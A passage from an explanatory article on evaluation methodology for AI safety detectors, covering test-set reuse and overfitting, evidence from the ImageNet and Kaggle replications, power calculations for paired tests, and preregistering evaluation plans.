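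In the version without a preset margin, the improvement has to exceed one standard error of the paired difference. A team can apply this rule to its own test set without special software. If a redesigned detector catches seven positives that the old version missed and misses four that it caught, the gain is three and the standard error is about 3.3, so the team would keep the old score on record. If the counts were 14 and 4, the gain of ten would exceed the standard error of 4.2. One standard error is a low threshold, and Blum and Hardt describe the test as a heuristic, so it slows overfitting but does not prove that an improvement is real.

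### Evidence that reuse can be harmless

The harm is often smaller in practice than these experiments suggest. Blum and Hardt reran a real competition from the contest website Kaggle, using 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. They found little overfitting, and their rule produced almost the same leaderboard as Kaggle's. They also used separate data to compare the top submission on the public leaderboard with each of the next nine. Only two of the nine differed significantly from it after a Bonferroni correction, so much of the order within the top ten may have been due to chance.

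Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that researchers had used as benchmarks for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, but accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Overfitting to the old test images probably doesn't explain the drop, because later models had the most opportunity to overfit and yet lost less accuracy than earlier ones. Each percentage point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the ranking of models hardly changed.

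Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, accuracy on ImageNet returned almost to its original level. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* also reports that a follow-up study of about 100 Kaggle competitions found little overfitting. However, *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), a broader study of automatic tuning, found that overfitting to the validation data caused some harm in about 40% of searches.

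*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) discusses several reasons why reuse did so little damage. Competing models make many of the same mistakes, so one is less likely to look better than another by luck. Researchers who only check whether they have beaten the previous best learn little about the test set, much as under the Ladder rule. Having many classes also seems to limit the damage.

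Safety classifiers share the first two advantages but usually have only two classes and far fewer cases. If 100 detectors all had a true recall of 90% and made independent errors, the highest measured recall would overstate the true recall by less than one point on 10,000 positives, but by about five points on 200. The ImageNet result is therefore weak evidence that a team can safely reuse a small test set of unsafe exchanges. It also mainly supports trusting rankings rather than exact scores. A drop like the 11 points seen on carefully matched images would be serious for a detector whose operators rely on a particular recall.

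The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and turning each one into a validation set after use. When there are few positives, evaluators need to hold some of them back from the start. This makes each set smaller but leaves at least one that no earlier result has influenced.

### What to fix in advance

A written plan, dated before anyone runs the detectors on the test set, removes most of these choices. For the running example, the plan could set recall at an FPR of 0.1% on ordinary traffic as the primary metric. It would also specify which validation negatives to use for setting each detector's threshold and what happens if the FPR on the test negatives exceeds the limit. It should also state how to group related cases, which paired test to use and when data collection ends.

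The plan next defines the family of tests. When positives are scarce, naming one primary comparison greatly reduces the number needed. Suppose the true gain in recall is 5 percentage points and the detectors disagree on 9% of positives, as in the opening example with 14 and 4 disagreements. McNemar's test then needs about 280 positives for an 80% chance of a significant result. If the comparison is one of ten under a Bonferroni correction, it needs about 480. Comparisons on other datasets, metrics and kinds of harm can go into a second group that the plan labels exploratory, with a limit on the false discovery rate and a retest of any significant results.

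The plan should also limit how many candidates may reach the test set, and the team should log every one it tries, including abandoned layers, seeds, prompts and thresholds. Even small choices can bias the results if they are made using the test set. When Cunningham and colleagues combined pairs of classifiers, they chose the weight of each by minimising the rate of successful attacks on the test set. Equal weights did almost as well for their best pair, so the bias there is probably small, but fixing equal weights in advance would have avoided it.

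Evidence from psychology suggests that committing to a plan in advance greatly affects how often studies report positive results. Patra and Jha cite a comparison of ordinary articles with Registered Reports, which journals accept based on their plans, before any results exist. The first hypothesis had a positive result in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the Registered Reports. Some of the gap may come from researchers choosing riskier hypotheses for Registered Reports, and some from journals rejecting ordinary papers with negative results. A team that runs its own tests can avoid losing negative results this way by committing to publish the primary comparison whichever detector wins.
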